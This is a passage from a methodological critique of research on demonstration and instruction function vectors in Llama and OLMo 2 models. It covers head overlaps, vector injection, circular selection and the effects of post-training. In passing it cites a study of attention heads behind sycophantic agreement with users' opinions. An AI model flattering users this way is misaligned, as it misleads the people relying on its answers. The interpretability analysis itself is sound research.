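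They do not say how many shared heads one should expect by chance, but this is easy to work out. The 3B model has 28 layers of 24 heads, 672 in all. If someone drew two lists of 20 heads at random, each head on one list would have a probability of 20/672 of being on the other, so the expected number of shared heads is

20 × 20 / 672 ≈ 0.6

The 8B model has 32 layers of 32 heads, 1,024 in all, so two random lists of 20 heads would share 20 × 20 / 1,024 ≈ 0.4 on average. The actual lists share about 12 times as many heads as random lists would in the smaller model and about ten times as many in the 8B model. Random lists would share seven or more heads in the smaller model less than once in a million draws, and four or more in the 8B model about four times in 10,000.

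The two groups are mostly distinct, but they share far more heads than two random lists would. The drop from seven shared heads in the 3B model to four in the 8B model is not good evidence that larger models separate the two kinds of prompt more. A list of 20 covers 3 per cent of the heads in the 3B model but only 2 per cent in the 8B model, so fewer shared heads would be expected in the larger model anyway.

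### A fairer estimate of chance

Random draws from the whole network make the overlap look more impressive than it is, because high-scoring heads are not spread evenly over the layers. Very early heads, for example, have little processed information to pass on. If both lists concentrate on the same layers, they will share more heads by accident. A fairer calculation keeps the number of heads that each list has in each layer and randomizes only which heads they are:

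expected overlap = Σ a(ℓ) × b(ℓ) / H, summed over all layers ℓ

where a(ℓ) and b(ℓ) are the numbers of demonstration heads and instruction heads in layer ℓ, and H is the number of heads per layer. Davidson and colleagues do not report this figure, though they plot every selected head by layer, so it could be calculated from their results.

Suppose, for illustration, that both lists came entirely from the same eight layers. The expected overlap would then be 20 × 20 / (8 × 24) ≈ 2.1 heads in the 3B model and 20 × 20 / (8 × 32) ≈ 1.6 in the 8B model. Seven shared heads in the 3B model would still be very unlikely by chance, with a probability of about 0.15 per cent. But four or more in the 8B model would occur in about 6 per cent of draws, so that overlap would no longer be striking.

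Two groups of heads can have similar depths but share few members. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared heads that have a high causal effect to heads whose output is similar whenever prompts illustrate the same concept, such as antonyms, regardless of format. The two groups had similar profiles across the layers, but their top-20 lists shared one head in the 8B Llama 3.1 model, none in the 70B version, four in the smaller of two Qwen models and one in the larger. The 8B Llama result suggests that similar depth alone need not produce an overlap of four. There is also reason not to read much into an overlap of four, since the smaller Qwen model had that many and Opiełka and colleagues still describe the two groups as largely distinct.

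### The most overlap one could hope for

The number of shared heads also needs to be compared with the largest overlap the method could detect. Running the demonstration search twice with different prompts would probably produce two different lists, because some heads near the cut-off would be replaced by others. If 14 of the 20 heads appeared in both lists, an overlap of seven with the instruction heads would be half of what the method could detect, rather than about a third of the full 20.

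The instruction list may be especially prone to this instability. Demonstration heads raise the probability of the correct answer by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points on average in the four main models, and instruction heads by only 0.3 to 0.7. The difference is largest at the top of the lists. Among the top 100 heads for each kind of prompt, the median scores are nearly equal in the 3B models. Davidson and colleagues infer that instructions involve a more diffuse set of heads. If many heads have similar, low scores, sampling noise can change which of them rank in the top 20.

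In their appendix, Davidson and colleagues provide part of the missing comparison. For each of the four main models, they show the top instruction heads for each of the six combinations of instruction length and baseline, and count how many of the six lists each head appears in. They report minimal deviation between the conditions. They also say that the heads did not differ greatly between baselines, but that one baseline was unlike the other two, and they then discuss instructions for other tasks as the exception.

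This suggests that neither the length of the instruction nor the type of meaningless text determines the list. But all six conditions used the same random seed, which fixes the data split and the sampled queries, so they don't show how much the list would change with a new sample. The appendix also has no similar check for demonstrations. Davidson and colleagues ran each condition only once, partly because Todd and colleagues had already obtained consistent results and partly because there were so many experiments. The search for instruction heads alone took about 3,600 runs.

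Pham and colleagues give a further reason for caution, because two methods of selecting heads for the same instructions chose mostly different heads, even with the same prompts and models. The first method was the causal search with random tokens as the baseline. The second traces the model's answer back through the network and estimates how much the answer depends on each head's attention to the essential words of the instruction, such as "country" in an instruction to name the country of a capital city. Vectors built from the traced heads were more accurate, by up to 19.4 percentage points, but that advantage largely disappeared when each task had its own list of heads instead of one list for all tasks.

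This result shows that two mostly distinct groups of heads can both induce a task that the model received in the same form. A small overlap between demonstration heads and instruction heads is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the model uses two different mechanisms. The result does not supply the missing upper limit, because the two methods measure different things, while Davidson and colleagues used the same kind of score for both prompts.

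### Where the heads lie

In the base models, the heads only on the instruction list are several layers deeper on average than those only on the demonstration list. In the post-trained models, the two groups are at almost the same depth, because the instruction heads are in earlier layers than in the base models. The heads on both lists tend to be in later layers.

The closer the two groups are in depth, the more heads they should share by chance, so the calculation that treats all layers alike is least suitable for the post-trained models, where the groups are closer together. If depth were the main source of the overlap, we would expect the overlap to grow after post-training. However, the number of shared heads stays the same, at seven in the 3B models and four in the 8B models. This is only a hint, because two groups with the same average depth can still occupy different layers.

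### What the shared heads write

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the shared heads produce the same output after demonstrations and instructions. For each task, they averaged the heads' outputs separately over demonstrations, short instructions and long instructions, then computed the cosine similarity between each pair of averages. The averages for short and long instructions were more similar to each other than either was to the average for demonstrations. The similarity between demonstrations and instructions was higher in later layers and did not differ between base and post-trained models.

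The rise in later layers fits the idea that the two kinds of prompt start from different evidence and converge on the same task. A simpler explanation is that some of the similarity may reflect the words the model is about to produce, since late layers are closer to the final prediction and the averages for one task cover similar sets of answers for both kinds of prompt.

Interpreting these similarities would also require knowing how much the outputs differ between tasks when the kind of prompt stays the same. Opiełka and colleagues found that this can matter a great deal. They gave models demonstrations of seven concepts, as either open-ended or multiple-choice questions, and built function vectors from the same set of heads for all formats. In the 70B Llama model, vectors for different concepts in the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while vectors for the same concept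 in the two formats were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity close to zero.

Yet when Opiełka and colleagues inserted average outputs from one format into prompts in the other, the search still identified the same heads. So a head can have a causal effect in both formats even though most of its output reflects the format. A low similarity between the outputs after demonstrations and after instructions may likewise reflect the layout of the prompt more than the task. Both formats in this experiment consisted of demonstrations, so even prompts of the same general kind can produce very different outputs from the same heads.

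## Swapping heads and activations between the two kinds of prompt

A function vector is built from a list of heads and the average outputs of those heads. The lists for demonstrations and instructions only partly overlap, so Davidson and colleagues could test combinations of the two. In one experiment, they added a task's demonstration vector and its instruction vector to the same prompt. In another, they built vectors from the heads found with one kind of prompt and the average outputs of those heads on the other kind.

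### Adding both vectors at once

If v(D) is the demonstration vector for a task and v(I) is its instruction vector, joint injection changes the residual stream at the last token from h(ℓ) to

h(ℓ) + v(D) + v(I)

Davidson and colleagues added both vectors after the same layer, about a third of the way through the model. In three of the four main models, accuracy was higher than with either vector alone. The exception was the base 8B model, where the instruction vector works poorly at this layer. They had extracted the two vectors independently and were surprised that adding both at one layer caused no apparent interference.

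They attribute the gain to different information in the two vectors, but part of it may come from the stronger intervention. When they added the same vector twice as a control, 2v(D) or 2v(I) worked about as well as v(D) + v(I) in some models and tests, and sometimes better.

If the two vectors were identical, adding them would give the same result as doubling one. So where doubling works as well as adding both, the gain over a single vector is no evidence that the two carry complementary information. Equal performance doesn't show that the vectors are the same either, since doubling one might happen to help as much as adding new information.

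Doubling a vector also only roughly matches the strength of the joint injection. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity c. The doubled vector has length 2, but the sum has length √(2 + 2c), which is 1.73 if c is 0.5 and 1.41 if the vectors are at right angles. The doubled vector could perform better because it is longer, or worse because it pushes the residual stream too far. A fairer control would try each vector at many strengths and compare its best result with that of the best combination. Davidson and colleagues leave the relative size of the two effects to future work.

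### Other tests and other layers

Davidson and colleagues also tested each doubled vector in the setting suited to the other kind. They injected doubled demonstration vectors when the prompt contained only the query, and doubled instruction vectors when shuffled examples came before the query. The doubled vectors performed as well as the joint injection less often in these mismatched tests, and the researchers infer that having both vectors helps with both forms of prompt.

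This result shows that the vectors aren't interchangeable, because identical vectors would behave alike in every setting. It is weaker evidence that they complement each other within one setting. In a mismatched test, the joint injection includes the vector that suits the setting, while the doubled vector is two copies of the other one, so the joint injection could perform better just because it includes the better vector. To show that the vectors carry complementary information, the joint injection has to outperform two copies of the better vector, but the two injections sometimes tie in that comparison.

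The choice of layer also affects the comparison. When Davidson and colleagues searched for the best pair of layers between a quarter and half of the model's depth, the doubled vector did less well relative to the joint injection. This may be because a second copy helps more at a poor layer, where a single vector has too little effect, than at a good one. The search may also have slightly favoured the joint injection by giving it more placements to try. In the 3B models, two different vectors can go into eight layers in 64 ways, but two copies of one vector can do so in only 36, because their order makes no difference.

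For three of the models, adding both vectors at the same layer worked best. In the base 8B model, the best combination added the instruction vector at layer 8 and the demonstration vector at layer 10. The instruction vector alone had worked best at layer 15, so the best layer for a vector evidently depends on what else is added.

Overall, the results suggest that the two vectors differ, and they give some support to the stronger claim that each adds something the other lacks. The method of Pham and colleagues could provide a cleaner test. It puts each head's average output back at that head, so there is no injection layer to choose, and each head contributes its usual amount instead of an arbitrary multiple. They used it only for instructions. Applying it to demonstrations and instructions together would require a rule for heads on both lists, because a head cannot output two averages at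 once.

### Heads from one kind of prompt, activations from the other

The second experiment takes function vectors apart. For each task, one can write

v(S,R) = Σ ā(ℓ,j; R), summed over the heads in list S

where S is the list of demonstration heads or of instruction heads, and ā(ℓ,j; R) is a head's average output after prompts of kind R. If S and R come from the same kind of prompt, this is the usual function vector. If they come from different kinds, the result is an incongruent function vector, for example the sum of what the demonstration heads write after an instruction.

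Davidson and colleagues borrow this design from brain imaging. To study face perception, researchers often show each volunteer faces and other objects and mark the region that responds more strongly to faces, a step neuroscientists call a functional localizer. They then record that region's activity during the main experiment. In the language model, searching for heads corresponds to the localizer, and averaging their outputs corresponds to the recording. An incongruent vector is made by finding the heads with one kind of prompt and averaging their outputs on the other.

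The incongruent vectors were less accurate than the regular ones in every case. If demonstrations and instructions relied on one common mechanism, it should have made little difference which of them was used to find the heads.

The two lists of heads might have differed partly because of sampling noise near the cut-off. If noise were the only reason, the swapped heads should do about as well as the original ones on new queries. Davidson and colleagues tested the vectors on a held-out 30 per cent of each dataset, and the swapped heads consistently did worse. The difference between the lists therefore seems to come at least partly from a real difference between the prompts.

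They also report that instruction heads with demonstration activations usually worked better than demonstration heads with instruction activations. This pattern held in six of the eight combinations of model and test. The exceptions were the two base models when the test used shuffled examples. The pattern became clearer when each vector went into its best layer.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that the heads a model uses for instructions also play a minor role with demonstrations, whereas the heads that matter for demonstrations are less useful for instructions. This fits their view that learning from demonstrations is the more basic ability.

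The difficulty is that the two incongruent vectors differ in both ingredients. Let A(S,R) be the accuracy with heads from list S and activations from prompts of kind R. The average advantage of demonstration activations, over both lists of heads, is

½[A(D,D) + A(I,D) − A(D,I) − A(I,I)]

and the average advantage of demonstration heads, over both kinds of activations, is

½[A(D,D) + A(D,I) − A(I,D) − A(I,I)]

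Subtracting the second from the first leaves A(I,D) − A(D,I), the difference between the two incongruent vectors. A positive difference therefore means that the source of the activations matters more than the source of the heads. Demonstrations might produce a stronger task signal in whichever heads one reads, and the incongruent vector with demonstration activations would then perform better even if instruction heads were not especially versatile.

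### Two groups of heads that should fail

To check that the asymmetry did not come from picking arbitrary heads, Davidson and colleagues built vectors from two other groups of heads. Vectors from the heads with the smallest absolute scores over both kinds of prompt left accuracy indistinguishable from the baseline without any vector. Vectors from the heads with the most negative scores often lowered accuracy below that baseline. The results were similar at the best layers and weaker in the mismatched tests.

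The first group shows that the averages of an arbitrary 20 heads are not enough to induce the task. They might have been, because every head's average comes from prompts that specify the task. The second group shows that heads with negative scores also have effects outside the test that produced those scores. Davidson and colleagues find these heads curious because the heads' average output after a good prompt makes the correct answer less likely.

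Neither group is very relevant to the asymmetry, which is a difference between two sets of heads that both work. Heads selected for having no effect are also very easy to outperform. The demonstration heads ranked 21st to 40th would be a harder comparison. If they worked as well with demonstration activations as the instruction heads do, it would be hard to argue that the instruction heads have any particular role with demonstrations.

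### How each group scores on the other's prompts

To explain the asymmetry, Davidson and colleagues looked up each group's scores in the search with the other kind of prompt. These are the mean CIEs per head:

| Model | Demonstration heads, demonstration prompts | Instruction heads, demonstration prompts | Demonstration heads, instruction prompts | Instruction heads, instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
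| Llama 3.2 (3B), base | 0.0139 | 0.0029 | 0.0018 | 0.0036 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), post-trained | 0.0256 | 0.0041 | 0.0027 | 0.0072 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), base | 0.0136 | 0.0031 | 0.0010 | 0.0028 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), post-trained | 0.0147 | 0.0037 | 0.0019 | 0.0067 |

Davidson and colleagues compare the cross-effects in the two middle columns. In all four models, instruction heads affect demonstration prompts more than demonstration heads affect instruction prompts, by 0.0011 to 0.0021. They take this as support for the asymmetry.

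But demonstration prompts also give much higher scores to their own heads. In the base 3B model, a cross-effect of 0.0029 is small beside the demonstration heads' 0.0139, while 0.0018 is half of the instruction heads' 0.0036. Dividing each cross-effect by the effect of the home group on the same prompts gives percentages that Davidson and colleagues do not report:

| Model | Instruction heads as a share of demonstration heads, on demonstration prompts | Demonstration heads as a share of instruction heads, on instruction prompts |
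|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B), base | 21% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), post-trained | 16% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), base | 23% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), post-trained | 25% | 28% |

By this measure the order reverses, and demonstration heads are the better substitutes in every model, although their lead in the post-trained 8B model is too small to mean much.

Comparing each group's effect across the two kinds of prompt, rather than comparing the two groups on the same prompts, supports Davidson and colleagues. On the other kind of prompt, instruction heads keep 81, 58, 109 and 54 per cent of their effect, in the order of the table, and demonstration heads keep 13, 11, 7 and 13 per cent. The 109 per cent is for the base 8B model, where instruction heads score slightly higher with demonstrations than with instructions.

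Dividing by the home group's effect on the same prompts corrects for any general tendency of demonstration prompts to produce larger effects. Dividing by the same heads' effect on their own kind of prompt corrects for one group being stronger than the other, but if effects really are larger with demonstrations, this ratio is too high for instruction heads and too low for demonstration heads. The raw comparison corrects for neither difference. Instruction heads are more useful on the other kind of prompt if "more useful" means producing a larger change in probability, but demonstration heads are more useful if it means coming closer to the heads that work best there.

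### What the median head can tell us

Davidson and colleagues argue that effects are not simply larger with demonstrations, because the median score over all heads is lower with demonstrations than with instructions in every model. In the base 3B model, the median is 0.0000004 with demonstrations and 0.0000021 with instructions. They describe the difference as up to an order of magnitude, though the largest ratio in their figures is about six.

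The reply does rule out the version of the objection in which demonstration prompts multiply every head's score by the same factor, because the median would then be higher as well.

The important objection, however, is that demonstrations clearly have the advantage among the highest-scoring heads. The median of the 672 heads describes a head that has almost no effect, and the average demonstration head in the base 3B model scores about 33,000 times as high. Across the four models, the mean score of the 20 best demonstration heads is 2.2 to 4.8 times that of the 20 best instruction heads. The ratio is 2.7 to 6.5 for the ten best heads on each side and 1.8 to 3.4 for the 100 best.

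Davidson and colleagues point out that the demonstration scores have a heavier upper tail, meaning that a few heads have exceptionally large effects. A distribution can have both a lower median and a heavier tail, so comparing medians doesn't resolve the objection. The medians would also be a poor unit of measurement. In the base 3B model, instruction heads would score 6,900 times the median on demonstration prompts, and demonstration heads would score 860 times the median on instruction prompts, mostly because both medians are close to zero.

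### When a difference depends on the scale

Psychologists have a general account of this kind of difficulty. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considers an imaginary memory experiment in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions. The probability of a correct answer falls further in one condition, which might seem to show that people forget faster there. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, because the effect of the delay depends on the condition.

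The researcher wants to know the quality of the stored information, which the probability of a correct answer measures only indirectly. Loftus draws four possible curves relating the two. Two preserve the difference in forgetting, one removes it, and one reverses it. If all we know is that better information produces more correct answers, we can safely interpret only a crossover interaction, in which the order of the conditions changes.

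Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) apply the point to research on forgetting and ageing in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. Accuracy is a bounded scale with floor and ceiling effects, which is one of the situations that *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists as affected.

Which vector loses more accuracy when its heads are swapped can depend on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or in odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the demonstration vector falls from 90 to 72 per cent when given instruction heads, and the instruction vector falls from 50 to 28 per cent when given demonstration heads. The demonstration vector loses less in percentage points, 18 against 22. But its odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of 3.5, from 9 to 2.6, while those of the instruction vector fall by a factor of 2.6, from 1 to 0.39.

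Accuracy can also hide how close a vector came to the right answer, because near misses count as errors. Pham and colleagues examined 41 failures on the antonym task and found that the correct word had an average rank of 4.3 among the model's candidates. In 26 of the failures, the model had given a synonym of the expected word or a prefix such as "un-", which could have been the start of a correct answer.

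The causal effects have a similar problem, because each CIE is a difference between two probabilities. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.20 after shuffled examples and 0.05 after a meaningless instruction. A CIE of 0.0029 would then raise the first probability by about 1.5 per cent of its value, and a CIE of 0.0018 would raise the second by 3.6 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, the smaller cross-effect would be the larger one. Whether this happens in the real models depends on the probabilities before patching, so the mean CIEs alone are not enough to determine which cross-effect is larger on that scale.

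One pattern in the table of mean CIEs does meet Loftus's condition. In all four models, demonstration heads have a higher mean CIE than instruction heads on demonstration prompts and a lower one on instruction prompts. Applying the same order-preserving transformation to all the scores cannot remove this reversal.

The same reversal makes it risky to say that one group of heads is stronger overall. A two-by-two table yields three effects: one for the rows, one for the columns, and their interaction. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, argue that the smallest is always uninterpretable. In all four models, the smallest effect is the average advantage of demonstration heads over instruction heads.

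### Choosing heads and testing them on the same scores

Another problem with the crossover is that the selection of the heads guarantees it. Demonstration heads are defined as the 20 heads with the highest scores on demonstration prompts. If the table reuses those scores, no other 20 heads can have a higher average on those prompts. The same holds for instruction heads on instruction prompts, so two different lists must produce a crossover, barring exact ties.

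In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call using the same data for selection and analysis "double dipping". They simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to condition D, then located it by selecting places that responded more to A than to D. Some places at the edge of the region qualified because noise had raised their response to A, so the selected region also seemed to respond more to A than to B. This false difference was significant at the 5 per cent level in 20 of 100 simulations, compared with about five expected from a valid test. The distortion did not appear in data that had not been used for selection.

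Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. At least 42 per cent contained an analysis of this kind, though they don't think the main claims of all those papers were wrong. The mistake is common when researchers use functional localizers, so the analogy that Davidson and colleagues draw carries the same risk.

Their published figures suggest that the table reuses the selection scores. Dividing the demonstration heads' home score by the instruction heads' home score gives 3.90, 3.57, 4.79 and 2.17 for the four models. A separate table compares the means of the 20 highest-scoring heads on each side and gives the same ratios, except that the last is 2.18. Davidson and colleagues also list the experiments they ran after selecting the heads, and the list includes no new scoring runs.

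This distorts the home scores more when the scores are noisier. In the extreme case, no head would have any effect, and all 672 scores in a 3B model would be random draws from a bell curve centered on zero. The best 20 would still average about 2.3 standard deviations above zero with the prompts that selected them and about zero with the other kind, so the table would show a perfect crossover even though no heads were specialized.

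The real scores are surely better than that, since each is an average over many prompts and tasks. The cross-effects are also well above zero, which pure noise would not produce. But the crossover adds no evidence beyond the fact that the lists differ. The loss of accuracy with swapped heads is better evidence that each group works best with its own kind of prompt, because it was measured on new queries.

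Circular selection also affects the percentages that reverse the asymmetry. It can inflate the home scores, which are the denominators, more than the cross-effects. Scores from fresh prompts would probably raise both percentages, and the reversal could grow or shrink depending on which set of home scores was more inflated. In the post-trained 8B model, a change of a few points would be enough to remove the reversal.

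### Heads that count twice

The two sets of ratios match closely, which also indicates that the averages cover all 20 heads in each group. The shared heads, seven in the 3B models and four in the 8B models, therefore count as both demonstration heads and instruction heads.

The shared heads could account for most of the cross-effects. In the base 3B model, the 20 instruction heads score 0.058 in total (20 × 0.0029) on demonstration prompts. If the other 13 heads contributed nothing, the seven shared heads would need to average 0.0083, which is less than the 0.0139 of a typical demonstration head. The 20 demonstration heads score 0.035 in total on instruction prompts. By the same calculation, the shared heads would need to average 0.0051, somewhat above the 0.0036 of a typical instruction head. In the 8B models, the four shared heads would need to average between 1.1 and 1.7 times as much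 as the heads identified for the kind of prompt being tested, which is possible if they rank high on both lists.

In that case, the raw cross-effects being compared would come from the same few heads under both kinds of prompt. The higher figure for demonstration prompts would mean that these heads have larger effects under those prompts. It would not indicate whether the heads found only with instructions are more versatile than those found only with demonstrations.

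The incongruent vectors have the same weakness. In the 3B models, the vector with instruction heads and demonstration activations shares seven of its 20 terms with the regular demonstration vector, so part of its remaining accuracy may come from heads that the swap did not change.

Leaving out the shared heads would remove this ambiguity but introduce a milder form of circular selection. A head found only with instructions is, by definition, not among the top 20 for demonstrations, which limits how well it can score there. It would therefore help to know where the heads found with only one kind of prompt rank among all heads on the other kind. The asymmetry would be much more convincing if most of the instruction-only heads came just below the cut-off on demonstration prompts, while most of the demonstration-only heads were scattered down the list on instruction prompts. Ranks within one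 kind of prompt also stay the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores.

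## Comparing base models with their post-trained versions

Researchers can swap heads and activations to compare two kinds of prompt inside one model. They can also keep the prompts the same and compare a base model with its post-trained version. If instruction heads help a model follow instructions, their effects should grow when the model learns to do so. The effects of demonstration heads should change much less, because base models can already learn from demonstrations.

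Post-training is a crude control because it adjusts weights throughout the network and may also make a model better at using demonstrations. A change in the instruction heads is therefore informative only if it exceeds the change in the demonstration heads.

### Four stages of OLMo 2

OLMo 2 suits this comparison because its developers released the 7B model at four stages: as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference optimization and after reinforcement learning. Davidson and colleagues extracted demonstration and instruction function vectors from all four. Demonstration vectors worked at every stage. Instruction vectors did worst in the base model, improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference optimization, and hardly changed in the final stage. Inserting the vectors at their best layers gave the same pattern.

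This looks like what the control predicts, except that the base model could already follow the instructions:

| OLMo 2 (7B) | Query only | Five best instructions | Ten correct examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 16.9% | 82.4% | 72.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 14.8% | 83.9% | 77.4% |
| After preference optimization | 14.0% | 83.2% | 76.9% |
| Final | 14.7% | 83.6% | 77.4% |

Accuracy with instructions rises by only 1.2 percentage points from the base to the final model, with standard errors of about 2 points, while accuracy with correct examples rises by 4.5 points. So the instruction vectors improved even though the model hardly got better at following these instructions. Davidson and colleagues average the heads' outputs only over prompts that the model answers correctly, so failed prompts don't explain the base model's weaker vectors either.

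Llama 2 (7B) fits the assumption behind the control better. Post-training raises its accuracy from 58 to 77 per cent with instructions, but only from 74 to 80 per cent with correct examples. Davidson and colleagues report that Llama 2's function vectors behave much like those of the newer models.

### Moving a vector into the base model

In OLMo 2, post-training might have made the selected heads write a more useful vector, or it might have made the later layers respond better to the vector they receive. To help distinguish these possibilities, Davidson and colleagues added instruction vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding base models.

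In three of the five pairs (OLMo 2, Llama 2 and the 8B Llama 3.1), accuracy rose substantially, nearly to the level the same vectors achieved in the post-trained models. The effect was even stronger in prompts with shuffled examples. The later layers of these base models can evidently already act on a good instruction vector, so the weakness lies largely in the vectors that the search extracts from the base models.

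Two further tests would make this more convincing. Transferring demonstration vectors in the same way would show whether the gain is specific to instructions. Adding the base model's instruction vector to the post-trained model would show how much the later layers contribute.

In the two Llama 3.2 pairs (1B and 3B), the transferred vectors had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. Davidson and colleagues note that these models are distilled (trained partly to imitate larger models), but they don't explain why distillation would block the transfer.

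A different kind of vector does transfer in the 3B pair. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, subtracted the post-trained model's residual stream on prompts without an instruction from its residual stream on the same prompts with one. They added the average difference to the base model and measured how much of the gap between the two models it closed:

R = (accuracy with the vector − base accuracy) / (post-trained accuracy − base accuracy)

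Recovery peaked clearly in the middle-to-late layers on all six tasks, which included writing in capitals and avoiding commas. The base 3B model can therefore respond to at least some vectors from its post-trained version. However, Sun and colleagues left out the other tasks in the benchmark because the method produced vectors for them that were too weak to use. The vectors they used also capture the difference in the whole residual stream, whereas an instruction function vector contains only the outputs of 20 heads.

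*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) reports that a steering vector transferred from the instruction-tuned version of the 2B Gemma 2 model to the base version can work better than the base model's own vector. This held both with and without a written instruction in the prompt.

Base models also seem to encode which instruction they were given. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) recorded the residual stream of OLMo 2 models at the last token of the instruction, before the query. A linear classifier identified which of eight tasks the instruction described with more than 98 per cent accuracy in both base and post-trained models. This test is fairly easy to pass, since instructions for different tasks tend to contain different words.

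Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that a base model can form these representations but needs post-training to select the right computation for the query. This is hard to reconcile with a base 7B model that follows simple instructions 82 per cent of the time and responds to a transferred vector. They traced the computation only in 1B models, so the conclusion may not extend to larger ones.

### Following individual heads through training

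Davidson and colleagues infer that post-training leaves the demonstration heads unchanged and gives the model another way to identify the task. Part of their evidence is that the number of heads on both lists stays the same. But that number could stay at seven even if the shared heads after post-training were different from those before it.

Their causal scores allow a more direct comparison. In the 8B Llama 3.1 model, the instruction heads' mean CIE is 2.4 times as high after post-training, while the demonstration heads' mean rises by only 7 per cent. This is close to what the control predicts. In the 3B model, the instruction heads' mean doubles, but the demonstration heads' mean also rises by 84 per cent, so the change is not very specific to instructions. These means cover the top 20 heads in each version, which may not be the same heads before and after post-training.

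A cleaner analysis would follow each head from the base model to the post-trained one. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) does this for a different behaviour, agreement with a user's stated opinion, in the 8B Llama 3.1 model. Post-training mostly amplified a mechanism the base model already had. Seven of the ten strongest heads in an early group were the same before and after post-training, as were nine of the ten strongest in a late group. The early heads changed more. The ten strongest in the post-trained model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

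*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares three base models with their post-trained versions. It reports that, for most tasks, the base models have fewer heads whose outputs correspond to words describing the task. However, these heads largely overlap between the two versions and have comparable causal effects.

A change in a head's effect also doesn't show that training stored the new ability in that head, because the head may receive better input from earlier layers. Sun and colleagues therefore transplanted weights instead of activations. They copied one component's weights from the post-trained model into the base model, ran the modified model on the same prompt, and measured how far its internal state moved towards the post-trained model's.

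The activation swaps mainly identified heads and MLP neurons in the middle layers, while the weight swaps identified MLP neurons in early layers. On the task of writing in capitals, removing a few of the important heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them alone recovered little. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. The heads seem to collect and pass on information that other components supply.

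However, the method may understate the role of the heads. Sun and colleagues swapped only two of each head's four weight matrices, because several heads can share the other two. The heads' scores therefore don't reflect any change in the shared matrices, including the one that determines what a head copies.

### How widely the instruction information is spread

The top demonstration heads have higher mean CIEs than the top instruction heads in all 12 models, not only the four main Llama models. The ratio of the means ranges from 2.1 to 4.8 for the top 20 heads and from 1.2 to 3.4 for the top 100. The ratio of the medians for the top 100 ranges from 0.49 to 1.85. In five models it is below 1, so the typical head among the top 100 has a larger effect with instructions.

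These ratios support the view of Davidson and colleagues that instruction information is more diffuse, and they can also show by how much. For each kind of prompt, the share of the top 100 heads' total score that belongs to the top 20 is

share = (20 × mean CIE of the top 20) / (100 × mean CIE of the top 100)

The last column below shows relative concentration, which is the share for demonstrations divided by the share for instructions. This equals the top-20 ratio divided by the top-100 ratio. Davidson and colleagues do not report it. Each cell lists the value for the base model first and the final post-trained model second.

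| Model | Ratio of means, top 20 | Ratio of medians, top 100 | Relative concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 4.1 → 3.5 | 1.11 → 1.26 | 1.63 → 1.42 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 3.9 → 3.6 | 1.04 → 1.03 | 1.52 → 1.44 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 4.8 → 2.2 | 1.85 → 1.27 | 1.42 → 1.23 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 3.8 → 3.8 | 0.96 → 1.71 | 1.76 → 1.39 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 2.1 → 2.7 | 0.49 → 0.84 | 1.66 → 1.52 |

If post-training mainly strengthened the instruction heads, the ratio of means should fall. It clearly falls in the 8B Llama model but rises in OLMo 2. The relative concentration, however, falls in all five pairs, so the instruction scores become more concentrated relative to the demonstration scores.

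In OLMo 2, the relative concentration falls from 1.66 in the base model to 1.60 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.52 after preference optimization, then stays at 1.52 in the final model. The instruction vectors improved in the same two stages. Post-training may have taken information that the base model already used and gathered it into fewer heads, which would explain why the vectors improved while accuracy with instructions hardly changed. Four values from one family of models are weak evidence for this, and the measure would also fall if the demonstration scores became more diffuse.

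Davidson and colleagues' scoring method could exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of prompt. Each demonstration score comes from one set of shuffled prompts per task, while each instruction score is an average over six conditions. Averaging over more conditions reduces noise, and noise inflates the top scores in a ranking. Using only one of the six instruction conditions would make the comparison fairer. But the same imbalance exists in base and post-trained models, so it doesn't readily explain why the concentration changes with training.

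Scores for single heads can also miss effects that depend on a combination of heads. Bigoulaeva and colleagues inserted the residual stream from the end of an instruction into a prompt without one, at one or two layers at a time. In a task about whether an animal can fly, inserting it at layers 3 and 7 together raised the rank of the correct answer far more than inserting it at either layer alone. Across their tasks and models, the joint effect tended to exceed the sum of the separate effects. If instruction heads interact in the same way, their individual scores will understate their effect as a group. They tested whole layers and used no demonstrations, so their results don't show whether this problem affects instructions more than demonstrations.

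### One cut-off for two distributions

If instruction information is spread across more heads than demonstration information, taking the top 20 heads for both kinds of prompt leaves out more of the instruction mechanism. This puts instruction vectors at a disadvantage when their accuracy is compared with that of demonstration vectors. The disadvantage is probably larger in base models, so some of the improvement after post-training may come from the 20-head cut-off.

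The cut-off also affects the overlap between the two groups. A demonstration head that ranks 30th for instructions would count as a head for demonstrations only, even if it contributes almost as much as the head ranked 20th. Extending the instruction list to 40 heads could add shared heads but not remove any, though chance alone would add some.

A fairer rule would set the number of heads separately for each kind of prompt. Researchers could add heads until the vector's accuracy stops improving, as Todd and colleagues did for demonstrations in GPT-J, or until both lists account for the same share of the total score.

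### Whether there is one set of instruction heads

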